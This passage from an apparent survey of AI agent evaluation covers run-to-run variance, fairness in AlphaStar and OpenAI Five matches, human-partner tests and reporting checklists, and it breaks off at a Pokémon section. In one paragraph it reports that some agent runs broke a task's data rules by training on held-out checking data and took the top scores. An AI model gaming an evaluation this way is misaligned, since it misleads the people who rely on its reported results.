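Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents ten times per setting on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and the temperature. They calculate that detecting a true improvement of two points takes about nine runs of all 500 tasks per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. One run can be enough to detect a ten-point improvement.

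"Tasks solved" can also mean very different things. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found a similar spread on business planning problems, where an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. The researchers had picked one of those runs because it was close to their main result, so the exact figures are less reliable than the size of the gap.

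On a single task, luck can easily reverse a ranking. On one *SaaS-Bench* task, the Qwen model scored 0.80 in the first run and 0.10 in the second, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 and then 0.70.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how often such reversals happen. Agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and were scored from 0 to 1 on how well the finished program separated late flights from punctual ones. Six agents, made from three harnesses and two models, each did the task 52 times. Their average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent, which was 0.0107. When two harnesses with the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of the possible draws of runs. Detecting the observed differences between harnesses would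 take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

The study covered only one task, so its run counts will not carry over to other tests. It also gives another reason to distrust the best score from several runs. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for checking the program, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

Some agents vary very little from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same 50 computer tasks five times. It fully solved 42 of them every time and six of them never, so only two tasks changed between success and failure. Results vary little on such tasks because the term p(1 − p) in the standard error is close to zero when success or failure is almost certain. It is largest when an agent succeeds half the time. But tasks that every agent solves, or that none solves, can't show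 which agent is better, and the tasks that separate agents best are often those with the most variable results.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose reporting consistency as a separate measure. If an agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its attempts at task t, its consistency over T tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

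An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both have an average success rate of 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, which includes consistency, had improved only slightly while success rates rose much faster.

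### More runs, more games or shorter games

Repeating runs is expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one run of one agent on GAIA, a set of research and web tasks, can cost $2,829. A public leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models once on nine benchmarks, and running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000. If a game cost $1,000, the 385 games per agent in the win-rate example would cost $770,000 for two agents. Game benchmarks differ in how they handle repetition. GameWorld, a suite of video games, reports repeated runs, while ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, has a single-run policy.

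With a fixed budget, a researcher has to choose between repeating the same games and adding new ones. As *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains, repeated attempts at one task measure the agent's own randomness, while new games test whether a result holds more widely. For M games with N runs each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{MN}},$$

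where σ<sub>game</sub> measures how much the agent's true average varies from game to game, and σ<sub>run</sub> how much its score varies between runs of one game. Suppose these are 30 and 20 points and there is money for 60 runs.

| Design | Error for these games only | Error for all games of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 games, 12 runs each | 2.6 | 13.7 |
| 20 games, 3 runs each | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 60 games, 1 run each | 2.6 | 4.7 |

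If the claim concerns only the games tested, the first term under the root drops out and all three designs are equally precise. If it concerns games of that kind in general, designs with more games are much more precise. But with one run per game, a researcher can't tell whether a low score reflects a difficult game or bad luck. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks, which can only be calculated with repeated runs. In this example, the share is 900/(900 + 400), or 69%.

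*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents learn unfamiliar games, uses the middle design, running each of 31 agents three times on each of 20 games. It reports the standard deviation between runs and warns that three runs give only a rough estimate of it. With any design, the agents being compared should play the same games, as Schaul and colleagues advised.

Dropping uninformative tasks saves some money. On ordinary question sets, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports a saving of only a factor of 2 to 3.5 from keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70% of the time.

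Shortening the games would also allow more runs, but it changes the test. An agent that plays only the first hour of a long adventure never has to remember what it did ten hours earlier. A short limit can also make agents look equal, as the 30-minute limit did in Atlantis. Keeping the full game and recording intermediate goals, such as levels completed, is safer because two agents that both fail to finish can still differ in how far they got.

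### When there is only one run

Some tests are too long and expensive to repeat. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues defend such tests in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Their examples include Anthropic's livestream of a Claude model playing Pokémon Red, in which the model was stuck in one place for nearly 80 hours, and a $20,000 project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. They concede that each test has "a sample size of 1", but argue that it can give early warning of what AI systems will soon be able to do, and that the records of a long run show failures that don't appear in an average score.

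One working compiler proves that the agent could build it under those conditions. It is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, since even an agent with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. One failure proves less, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time still fails once in five attempts. One run each isn't enough to rank two agents unless the gap between their scores is much larger than the usual variation between runs.

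A single run is worth publishing if the report gives the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, along with the cost and any human help. Without the number of attempts, readers would mistake a 5% success rate for a reliable skill if a team made 20 attempts and published only the one that worked. Kapoor and colleagues also ask evaluators to state how much help they allowed and to release the logs.

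## Tests with people in them: matches and human partners

Restarting a game with the same seed doesn't reset a human opponent. People get tired, learn from earlier games and may play differently once they know they are facing a machine. They also look at a screen and act with their hands, while a program can read values from the game and send commands directly, so a match between the two may measure eyesight and clicking speed as well as strategy.

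### AlphaStar's first matches

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees the enemy only where their own units can. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. In December 2018, DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten.

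Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and one of the human opponents, TLO, normally plays Zerg, yet DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), described these as "professional match conditions". AlphaStar also received a list of all visible units on the map, whereas a human sees one screenful in detail and has to move the camera to see the rest.

DeepMind presented AlphaStar's speed as modest. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that in short bursts AlphaStar's rate of effective actions was sometimes higher than either professional's. A few seconds of precise control can decide a battle, so the averages had left out the most important figure, AlphaStar's speed in those bursts.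 The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises one critic's analysis, which put the bursts at more than 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time.

AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that, in addition to a full count of actions, a fair comparison has to consider mouse accuracy, camera control and whether the actions take place in combat.

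DeepMind had meanwhile trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. It was almost as strong as the original on an internal leaderboard, and DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or a wider view. An internal rating is weak evidence for a claim about matches with people. In January 2019, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live game. According to AI Impacts, he won after finding a way to exploit its poor handling of its units. That result is also weak evidence, because it was one game against an agent trained for only seven days.

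### The anonymous ladder test

Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair because of AlphaStar's superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind then worked with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher, on new conditions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the result.

| | December 2018 matches | 2019 ladder test |
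|---|---|---|
| View | all visible units at once | a movable camera and an overview map |
| Actions | looser limit | at most 22 in any five seconds |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | about 110 ms, plus a wait the agent chose in advance, 370 ms on average |
| Races | Protoss only | all three |
| Maps | one | four |
| Opponents | two professionals | players matched by the online ranking system |
| Games | 10 | 90 |

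According to DeepMind's October 2019 *AlphaStar* post, one agent action can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's counter may record as three actions. The cap of 22 agent actions in five seconds therefore allows 264 a minute, or up to 792 on the game's counter. Camera movements count towards the cap, although the game doesn't count them.

This time DeepMind published peaks as well as averages. Playing Protoss, AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute and human players averaged 165. AlphaStar exceeded 503 only 0.1% of the time, while the humans exceeded 739 that often. AlphaStar also had slightly higher averages and much lower peaks than humans when playing the other two races.

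AlphaStar played on the ladder, StarCraft's online ranking system, under anonymous accounts. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* invited European players to opt in without telling them which games would be against AlphaStar, and most players agreed. The ranking system chose the opponents and maps, so DeepMind could not pick favourable opponents and the opponents could not prepare for a machine. The secrecy had broken down after 50 games in an earlier round, so the team spread the final games over several accounts.

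The final agents won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. To convert such results into a rating, Vinyals and colleagues used Blizzard's model of the chance that a player with rating r beats one with rating r<sub>i</sub>:

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right).$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so equally rated players each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 568 points higher has an 84% chance. The agent's rating is the value of r that makes its results most likely. The Terran and Zerg agents won the same number of matches, but the Terran agent was rated higher, at 6,048 to 5,835, because it had met stronger opponents. The Protoss agent reached 6,275. The team checked the method on TLO's last 200 matches and got a rating of 6,334, two points below his official average.

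Thirty games leave a wide margin of error. By this formula, the 95% interval for an agent that wins 18 of 30 extends about 260 points in each direction. But even the bottom of the Zerg agent's interval would be above about 99.5% of ranked players, so the main result, that AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of them on average, must be close to correct.

The conditions were still not equal. AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues' list of its observations includes facts that a human has to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades and units hidden behind others. TLO said the agent's play felt "very fair", but he had advised the team and was a co-author.

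Anonymity also kept opponents from searching for AlphaStar's weaknesses over many games, because they didn't know when they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not directly measure how easily repeated play could exploit it.

### OpenAI Five and the open arena

OpenAI Five is OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. Then, for four days, it played anyone who wanted to try.

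*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agent received about 16,000 values at each step, covering everything its team could see, while a human has to click around the map to find the same information. The agent chose an action 7.5 times a second and took 217 milliseconds on average to react, compared with about 250 for people in simple visual tests. Players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes, and several items were unavailable. Hand-written rules bought the agent's items and chose the order in which its heroes learned abilities. Berner and colleagues believe that the differences in what the two sides saw did not significantly bias the comparison, but they report no measurement of the effect.

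OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 public games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after the choice of heroes. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, and one team won ten games in a row, as Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveling the Playing Field*. An agent that loses about 1% of its games by chance would almost never lose ten consecutive games to the same team, so that team had probably found a weakness that the two games against OG could not have revealed.

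### Whether a fair match is possible

Canaan and colleagues sort the objections to matches like these into seven dimensions of fairness. The right-hand column applies them to AlphaStar's ladder test.

| Dimension | Question | AlphaStar on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides perceive the same things? | similar camera, but some facts that people must infer |
| Output | Can both act with the same speed and precision? | capped speed, more flexible selection of units |
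| Experience | Have both played the same amount? | each agent trained on 16,000 simultaneous matches for 44 days |
| Knowledge | Have both had access to the same compiled knowledge? | AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | one consumer graphics processor, with no clear human equivalent |
| Psychology | Do nerves and fatigue affect both? | only the human |
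| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world? | the human knows far more |

Canaan and colleagues argue that no match can be equal on all seven, because removing one difference leaves or creates another. A program that has to play from the pixels on the screen can still measure distances better than a person, who can guess that a coin is worth collecting and a fire is not. If the program has to press real keys with a robotic hand, the match also tests robotics. Nobody can say how much of a player's brain power goes into the game. Adding random errors to imitate nerves would defeat the purpose of building a strong player. Matching experience and common sense would require living a human life, so only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on equal terms. They conclude that no win at a single game can establish human-level intelligence.

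This conclusion is sound, but it doesn't rule out more modest comparisons. The claim that AlphaStar, with these limits, outranks 99.8% of ladder players can be true and informative even though AlphaStar never gets nervous. Contests between people are unequal too. Canaan and colleagues observe that sports regulate input and output, for example with weight classes, but treat greater knowledge or steadier nerves as part of a player's skill. They also say that benchmarks with unequal conditions have value, partly because later research often removes some of the machine's advantages.

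Stating the differences isn't enough, though. DeepMind disclosed in January 2019 that AlphaStar had no camera and accurately reported its average speed, but readers still could not tell how much either contributed to the wins. Testers should limit the advantages that would turn the contest into a different game, and vary the others to measure their effect.

In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues retrained AlphaStar with different action caps and rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of other programs. Halving the cap hardly changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411 and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392, possibly because the agents spent their training perfecting fast control instead of learning varied strategies. In another test, agents trained only to imitate human games beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time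 without the camera restriction and 87% with it. These experiments used simplified conditions and no human opponents, so they can't show how the camera restriction would have changed the ten games of December 2018. They do show that the restriction weakened the agent and that a higher speed limit would not necessarily have made it stronger.

Unequal conditions matter less when a test compares two models, since both can use the same interface, but they matter again when a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 compares models with a human baseline.

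### Replaying a human partner

Some agents are meant to help people instead of beating them, so the human is part of the task. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) studies agents for the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms with furniture and movable objects. One player gives instructions or asks questions, and the other carries them out or answers.

The most direct test is to let people instruct the agent live, but this is slow. The team used about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. Live testing is also hard to control, because people give somewhat easier instructions to an agent that seems less capable.

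The team's alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, fixes the human's side of the interaction:

1. Researchers choose recordings of two people playing together that the agents have not trained on. The first version had 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories.
2. The software replays a recording up to a chosen point and makes the agent repeat exactly what the human helper did.
3. At that point, often just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 attempts.
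4. Human raters watch videos of the attempts and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the share of successful attempts.

In one scenario, the agent had to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow one. A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. An unsuccessful one picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

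Every agent now faces the same instructions in the same rooms, and researchers can repeat each situation to average out chance. Rating a video is faster than playing, so the suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours. The team could test 5.5 times as many agents per month with a quarter fewer raters. Scoring each kind of task separately also exposed lucky guessing. An agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, many of which had only a few likely answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions.

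To check the suite against live evaluation, the team compared how different methods ranked the same kind of agents.

| Method | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks with automatic scoring | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

Predicting human actions is a poor guide because the measure gives a decisive grasp the same weight as a moment of doing nothing. The suite did best, but part of its lead over the scripted tasks could be chance. The significance levels reported for the first two methods imply a sample of about 19 agents, which gives its correlation of 0.81 a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.92.

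The suite's main weakness is that the human partner does nothing after the agent takes over. The partner's recorded actions would rarely make sense once the agent had done something different, so the Interactive Agents Team freezes the partner. The agent can't hand the partner an object, or ask which candle they meant and get an answer. Researchers can split a recorded conversation into several scenarios and test one reply at a time, but each scenario starts from a history that a competent human created. In a live session, an agent has to deal with the confusion its own earlier mistakes caused. The team suggests letting another trained agent play the partner, which would restore the responses but make the score also depend on that agent's behaviour.

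The suite also does not measure whether an agent is fast enough to use. The team's best agent was too large to run in real time, so the team could not test it live. Outside researchers can't repeat the results because DeepMind did not release the environment, the recordings or the rating tools.

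## Proposed reporting standards

AlphaStar's wins over professionals gave other researchers little to compare their own programs with. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) proposed a common report format so that readers could compare programs tested by different teams. The proposal was meant for game studios as well as researchers. Monte-Carlo Tree Search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations, had done well in research competitions for a decade but had much less impact on commercial games. Volz and Naujoks suggest that studios on tight budgets won't pay to learn a new method unless its benefits are clear, and the published results didn't make them clear.

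### Milestones, competitions and benchmarks

AlphaStar's matches and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov were milestone challenges in Volz and Naujoks' terms, each a single problem in one environment under fixed constraints. A milestone can push research forward, but it reveals little about why a program won. The winning program often combines many parts and needs so much computing that nobody can test variations of it. There is usually no second program to compare it with, and comparing it with people raises the fairness problems that Canaan and colleagues describe.

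A competition tests many programs under one set of rules and picks a winner. Any rule for winning favours some approaches, and entrants may tune their programs to it. Volz and Naujoks reviewed all the competitions at the 2019 IEEE Conference on Games and found that each had its own software framework, which made it impractical or impossible to test the same programs in several of them. The results also apply only to the competition's settings. A program that wins when entrants have 40 milliseconds per move may not win when they have a minute.

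A benchmark is a set of test cases that examine different aspects of a program, ideally covering every kind of challenge it will meet in its intended use. It doesn't need an overall winner, since one program may plan well and another react quickly. To study a single ability, Volz and Naujoks suggest choosing several tasks that share only that ability and, where possible, offering each at several levels of difficulty.

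They list ten requirements. A benchmark should:

1. produce measurable results with a clearly defined target;
2. allow conclusions that are useful for a research question or a commercial game;
3. be interpretable, which takes a basic understanding of the tasks and baselines such as a random player and average human players;
4. support conclusions that carry over to similar games and settings, or at least disclose their known limits;
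5. be reproducible, with enough runs for stable statistics if the results vary by chance;
6. be robust, so that a slight change such as the colour of an object has no significant effect;
7. allow comparisons between programs that were tested independently, without new experiments;
8. be affordable on commonly available computers;
9. disclose any deliberate bias in the choice of tasks;
10. account for the complexity of each program.

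These aims have no thresholds, so two teams could meet them in very different ways. Reproducibility also conflicts with affordability, since few teams can afford as many runs as Agarwal and colleagues needed on Atari 100k. Volz and Naujoks don't say which should take priority.

### The three-part report

To meet these requirements, Volz and Naujoks want every report to describe the problem, the program and how its performance was measured. They took this structure from the report of a December 2019 seminar in Germany. According to Dagstuhl's *Artificial and Computational Intelligence in Games* page, the seminar's organisers included Tom Schaul and Julian Togelius, who had argued in 2011 for using games as tests.

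The problem description has four parts. The task includes its obstacles and the abilities that help a player overcome them. The performance measure includes when the player receives feedback and how detailed it is. The interface covers what the program observes, which actions it can choose and any extra help, such as recordings of human play or a simulator for trying out moves. Constraints include the time allowed per move. Most differences between Atari papers, such as the action set and the time limit, would appear under the interface or the constraints.

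The second part covers the program's complexity: its hardware and software, the computation it used, the size of the trained model, how hard it is to implement, and the knowledge that people built in by hand. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a program won because of a better method or a more powerful computer. OpenAI Five's hand-written rules for buying items would count as built-in knowledge.

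The third part explains how the team measured performance. It identifies the adversary, which may be the game itself, a built-in opponent, competing programs or people. It also states the sources of variety in the test, such as chance events, different levels or different games, and how the team combined the results into a score.

### Absolute measures and rankings

Competitions usually score entrants relative to one another. Suppose programs X and Y play ten games, and X leads with six wins to Y's four. A third program, Z, then joins and plays ten games against each of them, winning five against X and none against Y. X now has 11 wins and Y has 14, so Y takes first place although neither program has changed. Ratings such as Elo, the system used in chess, adjust for opponents' strength but still depend on who else has played.

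Volz and Naujoks recommend absolute measures for benchmarks, such as the score in a single-player game or the win rate against fixed opponents. If a program wins 60% of its games against a fixed opponent, that figure stays the same no matter which other programs are evaluated, and another team can test its own program against the same opponent years later.

Testing against fixed opponents has weaknesses too. A program may learn one sequence of moves that always beats a predictable opponent, much as the Brute memorised button presses in Atari games. Varying the starting positions helps with this. The test also can't distinguish between programs once they win every game, so it helps to use several fixed opponents of different strengths.

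Volz and Naujoks warn that if journals and conferences accept only papers that improve a benchmark score, researchers will produce many small modifications that raise the score slightly but add little knowledge. They do not want benchmarks to be the only test of whether a method succeeds or a paper deserves publication.

### A filled-in report

Suppose a team tests a language model on Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. The model's opponent is a search program that looks four moves ahead. All the numbers in this example are invented.

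| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Problem** | |
| Task | Win at Connect Four. The main obstacle is the number of possible continuations, and planning ahead and spotting threats should help. |
| Performance measure | Win, draw or loss, known only at the end of each game |
| Interface | The model receives the board as six lines of text and answers with a column number. It can choose a full column, which is an invalid move. It has no simulator. |
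| Constraints | 60 seconds per move |
| **Program** | |
| Hardware and software | The developer's servers, details unknown, and a Python harness on a laptop |
| Computation | 1,400 moves at about 1,500 tokens each, or 2.1 million tokens, for $21 |
| Model complexity | Not disclosed by the developer |
| Implementation complexity | 300 lines of harness code |
| Human knowledge | The rules, and advice to prefer the centre column |
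| **Performance** | |
| Adversary | One fixed search program, which chooses at random between equally good moves |
| Variety | 100 different positions with four discs already on the board. The model plays each colour 50 times. |
| Aggregation | 58 wins, 4 draws and 38 losses, for a win rate of 58% (95% interval 48 to 68%) |
| Baselines | Against the same opponent, a random player won 1 game in 100 and a search program that looks six moves ahead won 71. |

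This report shows that the model is far better than random play, but the interval for its win rate includes 50%, so 100 games are too few to establish that it wins more than half the time. Another team could use the report to write the same search program and test a different model on the same positions.

The task field is the least certain. Volz and Naujoks concede that they have no complete classification of tasks in games, and that cognitive scientists haven't agreed on one either. Players can also use different abilities to deal with the same obstacle. A player who can't see part of the board might remember what was there, choose a plan that works whatever is there, or react quickly when the hidden pieces appear. We can't tell from a win rate which of these the player did.

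A result may not hold for a larger version of the same game. Volz and Naujoks cite Connect-X, a contest on the website Kaggle in which the number of discs to line up can vary. On small boards with short lines, a program can play perfectly by searching every continuation. On large boards this takes too much computing power, although the rules have hardly changed.

### What the 2020 template lacks

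A team could complete every field above and still leave out five facts about a language-model player.

| Missing field | Entry for the Connect Four test |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's exact version label, and the dates of the games |
| Prompt | The full text of the instructions |
| Memory | The current board only, with no earlier moves or reasoning |
| Tools | None. The model cannot run code. |
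| Retries | Two further tries after an invalid move. The team restarted no games and counted all of them. |

The older fields partly cover this. Strategy advice in the prompt counts as human knowledge, and Volz and Naujoks ask teams to make their software available. But nothing in the template would prompt a team to state its retry rule, which can change the result. Suppose the model chose a full column in 12 games, received another try each time and won nine of those games. If another team's harness counted an invalid move as a loss, the same model would have won 49 games instead of 58.

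Tools could matter even more, because a model that can run code could write a search program that looks further ahead than the opponent and chooses every move. Memory probably matters little in Connect Four, where the board shows everything a player needs, but it matters a great deal in a game with hidden rooms or unfamiliar rules.

Some reporting fields from 2020 matter just as much for the new players. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes a test where GPT-6 Astra played 100 short computer-generated games. It passed 75% of them when the game paused while it thought, and 9% when the game kept running. Leading agents that could write code wrote programs to monitor the game and react for them. A report on this test would be close to useless if it omitted either the time limit or the permission to write code.

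### Two proposals from 2026

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, address tests of systems that act over time, including games. They call a test interactive if what the system meets next depends on what it did before, and if that dependence matters for the result. A conversation with a fixed script doesn't qualify, however many turns it has. They describe any evaluation as a function

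$$E: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y},$$

where X is the evidence that the evaluator accepts, Y is the set of possible judgements, such as scores or rankings, and E is the procedure that leads from one to the other. Anyone who designs an interactive test therefore has to answer two questions: which records of the interaction count as evidence, and how does the evaluator turn them into a judgement?

In the Connect Four test, the evidence could be just the 100 results, and the procedure would be to count the wins. If the team also kept every move, it could measure how often the model blocked an immediate threat. Two models might both win 58% of their games while one blocks 95% of such threats and the other 70%. The second model presumably plays better in other ways, but it might do much worse against an opponent that creates more threats.

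Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of existing benchmarks and found that many record the whole interaction but score only the final success. They argue that counting only successes also involves a choice, because it treats all successful attempts as equal. This is their answer to the objection that success is the only solid measure and that judging the process is subjective. Treating all successes as equal can be a bad choice for a coding agent, because a program may pass its tests and still damage something else. It is reasonable in Connect Four, where a lucky win counts as much as a brilliant one under the rules. There the record of moves is mainly useful for explaining and checking the win rate.

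They make five demands of test designers:

- Specify the whole system, not just the model's name, and which records count as evidence.
- Specify the protocol, including starting positions, allowed actions, what the system observes, how opponents behave, when a run stops and what carries over to the next one.
- Test whether the system can recover when something goes wrong, such as a misleading message or a tool that fails.
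- Report results, process and risks separately, even if a single score combines them.
- Share environments, log formats and reporting templates, but keep a variety of tasks and protocols.

The last demand reflects a worry, which Volz and Naujoks share, that if everyone adopts the same few environments, researchers will define skill as whatever those environments measure. Xuan and colleagues would standardize how researchers describe tests but leave them free to design different ones.

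Critics could also object that interactive tests mix up the model with the harness, the engineering around it. Xuan and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers must state whether they are evaluating the model or the complete agent. Researchers comparing models should control and describe the harness, while those comparing complete agents should treat it as part of what they are testing.

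*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from September 2026, has a shorter and more practical list. For a reproducible evaluation, it requires teams to report the model and game engine versions, prompts, forms of observation and action, tool permissions, randomness settings, and number of retries. It also separates three kinds of success that teams often report as one: success at the first attempt, success after a repair, and the best of several attempts. If a team can't release a component, such as a commercial game, the survey recommends describing its interface and keeping typical inputs, outputs and logs.

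The table shows which of the five missing facts each proposal names explicitly.

| | Volz and Naujoks | Xuan and colleagues | *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | no | model identity | yes |
| Prompt | no | yes | yes |
| Memory | no | yes | not in its list |
| Tools | no | yes | yes |
| Retries | no | yes | yes |

Neither of the 2026 proposals is complete on its own, and none of the three has a separate field for contamination. Connect Four is well known, so a language model's training data almost certainly includes advice on how to play it. The survey describes one way to measure the effect of such advice. In SpireBench, a test based on the card game Slay the Spire, researchers consistently replaced every term in the game with a new name and found that part of the models' performance depended on prior knowledge of the game. A report could include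 a score from a similarly renamed version of the game next to the ordinary score.

### Whether checklists change practice

Volz and Naujoks called their guidelines a starting point for discussion and planned to try them on several games. No study appears to have measured how many researchers have used them, and the poor disclosure that Moghadasi and Ghaderi found in agent benchmarks doesn't suggest that many have. Researchers in general game playing, where one program has to play any game from a description of its rules, have made similar appeals. In *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing*, Kowalski and Szykuła look back on nearly fifteen years of experiments in which researchers used "chaotic methods" because they had nothing better, and offer their own recommendations.

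Other fields have more experience with reporting rules, usually checklists that authors complete when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced one in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) explains that the checklist's designers drew on one from the journal Nature, and cites evidence that a standard for reporting clinical trials had made reports more complete on 22 items.

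Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, examined 10,405 checklists from four language technology conferences. They found signs that authors reported more about how much computing they used, their settings and the spread of their results after the conferences introduced the checklist, though the improvement may then have stalled. Most reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist useful.

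But the comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect. The figures from before the checklist come from people who read the papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own work, sometimes too generously. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except where authors answered "yes" to everything. The researchers suspect that some of these authors simply ticked every box.

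Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, found clearer signs of this in the checklists of 3,214 papers from a 2025 conference. Authors who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of their explanations were poor, often very short or missing. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a main question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions.

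*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* offers the strongest evidence that asking for a reporting checklist is not enough. It covered 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE, and the journal requested a completed checklist for a randomly chosen half. No manuscript in either group met the guidelines in full. Only the description of how the animals were kept improved, with compliance rising from 52.1% to 74.1%. Full compliance was a very demanding target, since reviewers assessed 108 items, but an effective checklist should have improved more than one of them.

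Compulsory checklists seem to do better. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review of 943 biomedical articles in which compulsory checklists increased the reporting of the main methods by 65%. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* also refers to better reporting in ten Nature journals that required a checklist. However, the same study found three papers submitted with a completed checklist, and the ticked items didn't always match the published text. How well a checklist works may depend on whether an editor reads the answers and sends incomplete papers back.

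Better reporting is also only a means to reproducible results. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that most studies of checklists measure how much authors report, not whether anyone can reproduce the results. Even a complete Connect Four report would be of little use if the search program behaved differently on another computer.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who invented the results could tick every box. Publishing working code doesn't prove that it produced the numbers in the paper, and researchers don't always publish code that works. In a study of nearly 750 papers from computer-security conferences, 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those ran successfully.

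Keita and Homan want independent software to monitor each experiment and sign a record of it that the researchers can't alter. The record would also count failed and interrupted runs, so a team could no longer play five sets of games and publish only the best one, unless it ran the others without the software. That would address selective reporting better than any checklist can, but it wouldn't make the test itself fair. A signed record would confirm that the Connect Four model won 58 games, but readers would still need to know that in nine of those wins the model got a second try after an invalid move.

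Reporting is easier to automate for game tests than for animal research. The harness already handles every prompt, tool call, invalid move and restart, so it can generate most of the report. If the team also publishes the logs, readers can count the invalid moves and work out what the score would have been under a stricter rule.

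## Pokémon: the same game, different software around the model

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores a region called Kanto, catches and trains creatures, gets through mazes, and wins eight badges by beating the leaders of eight gyms. The game ends when the player defeats four strong trainers called the Elite Four, and then a champion. Children can finish it, and viewers can easily see how far a player has got. In 2025 Pokémon became a popular public test of language models, but each model played with a different harness, so the results were even harder to compare than the Atari scores.

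### Three livestreams

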